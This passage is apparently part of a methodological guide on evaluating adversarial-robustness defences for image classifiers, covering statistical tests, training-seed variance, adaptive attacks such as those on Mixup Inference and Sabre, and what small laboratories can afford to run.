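At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 point either way. On 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval is about 3 points either way.

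The difference between two models would have a larger error if each were tested on its own sample: about 0.7 points with 10,000 images per model and 2.2 points with 1,000. Testing both on the same images usually gives a more precise comparison, because only images on which the results differ matter. Let b be the number of images that only the defended model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the control gets right. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/N, and if the models are equally robust, its standard error is about

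√(b + c) / N

This is the basis of McNemar's test. Suppose that in the two-by-two example b is 600 and c is 400, out of 10,000 images. The defence gains 2 points with a standard error of 0.3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gain. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the standard error is 1 point and the 2-point gain is barely statistically significant. Readers can run this test only if researchers publish the result for each image.

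### Training seeds

McNemar's test compares two particular models, but researchers usually want to make a claim about a training method. The model a method produces depends partly on the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training images. Researchers therefore need to train several models with each method, using different seeds.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five CIFAR-10 runs with and without a new component. Mean robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 54.91% with the component and 52.6% without it. The standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.18 points, so a lucky seed can't explain the 2.3-point gain. Repeated training doesn't rule out a weak attack, however, because a weak attack can overestimate robustness in every run.

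Some methods vary much more. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, 17 of 21 methods had a standard deviation below 1 point under AutoAttack, but FGSM-RS had one of 5.3 points. The randomness of the attack itself matters far less. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on one CIFAR-10 model, the standard deviation was 0.016 points. Repeating the attack therefore can't replace repeating the training.

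Certified robustness can vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. Their clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At one attack budget, a verification program certified an average of 54.3% of inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

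This comparison probably overstates the problem for those papers. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and results may vary less with methods designed to produce certifiable networks. The 28.9 points also come from the budget with the largest spread, and each network was tested on only 100 inputs. But all ten were tested on the same inputs, so the choice of inputs doesn't explain why their scores differed so much.

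### Attacks designed for the defence

Even with careful controls and statistics, a comparison is misleading if the attack misses most of the defended model's errors. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger ones for every defence and reduced most of the models to the accuracy of a baseline without the defence.

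One of these defences, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the model's answers. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random blends at each step of the attack, which reduced robust accuracy to 43.9%. The baseline scored 42.5%, so the apparent gain of 14.5 points shrank to 1.4.

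Some defences made adversarial training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained version of the defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. By estimating a smoother gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the input, they reduced its accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 0.16%. A likely reason for such failures is that training used an attack that the defence had already weakened, so the model never learned to resist stronger ones. A defence that includes adversarial training should therefore be compared with a control model that uses adversarial training alone.

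The paper on Sabre, a defence that filters noise from inputs before classification, contained several warning signs. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that Sabre's accuracy on a set of speech recordings rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD, although correctly measured robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. The Sabre paper also reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of half the full range of pixel values, which is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, so that no classifier could do better than guessing.

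The baseline was also too weak. Sabre's designers reported about 30% accuracy under attack for adversarial training on MNIST, where a correct implementation reaches about 90%. They replied that they had trained it with seven attack steps instead of the usual 40. That may explain the low score, but a weak baseline still makes their defence look better than it should.

A fault in the test code caused Sabre's high scores by replacing the filter's gradient with a much less useful estimate. When Carlini corrected one line, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The designers then released three more versions, and Carlini broke each one. The second version rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white, and attacks on it succeeded 21% of the time. An earlier paper had reported an attack success rate of only 13% for rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to make the model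 less robust.

In their reply, the designers partly attributed the rise in accuracy under attack to standard attack code, which also alters inputs that the model already gets wrong and can accidentally turn wrong answers into right ones. Researchers can avoid this by counting as a failure every input that the model misclassifies without an attack.

### What a checklist can't prove

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues covers several of Sabre's faults. They recommend checking that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, that larger budgets lower accuracy, and that a large enough budget lowers it to the level of random guessing. Doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. Failing one of these checks usually means something is wrong with the attack, but passing them all proves much less. They call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

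The same is true of the five symptoms of masked gradients. Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and shows none of them. The team trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with adversarial training at 4/255, with and without the noise:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
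| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add almost 10 points of robustness. But when the attacker averages the gradient over 25 random draws, the defended model is 6.4 points less robust than its control.

### What a small laboratory can afford

A laboratory with one graphics processor can run a controlled comparison on small images. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and weight averaging in just under two hours. If the new defence takes about as long, training all four models in a two-by-two comparison with three seeds each takes about a day. The same comparison on Tiny-ImageNet takes about four days.

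Tuning and testing can take longer than the final training runs. Twenty tuning trials for each of two methods would add more than three days on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours to run AutoAttack on one WideResNet-28-10, although weaker models take less time because the attack succeeds sooner. Researchers can use a faster attack during tuning and save AutoAttack for the final models.

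It makes sense to try to break the defence before training any controls. A successful attack makes the remaining experiments unnecessary, and designing one takes more thought than computation. Releasing the code and trained models also helps other researchers test the defence. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined published defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

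If the defence survives, the most important control is the finished system without it, trained with the same recipe. Training each version with three seeds takes six runs, or about 12 hours on CIFAR-10. The next priority is tuning the baseline's most influential settings, especially weight decay and when training stops. Training a standard model with the same recipe takes little extra compute because it involves no attacks, and measuring accuracy on clean and noisy images is quick.

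The laboratory can then leave out the models trained with the old recipe, the extra datasets, and any attacks that closely resemble one another. One baseline with matching clean accuracy can replace a full trade-off curve. Croce and colleagues provide more than 80 trained models for free. These give a rough idea of how a new defence compares with older ones, but they can't replace the control because their training recipes differ.

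Leaving out experiments limits what the designers can claim. A result from one small network on CIFAR-10 supports a claim only about that network and dataset. A second architecture is the most useful addition for supporting a broader claim. *SoK* suggests a public list of baseline results, since no single team has the resources to test every attack and defence. The list would help small laboratories most if it included the training recipe, the tuning effort and the results for each seed.
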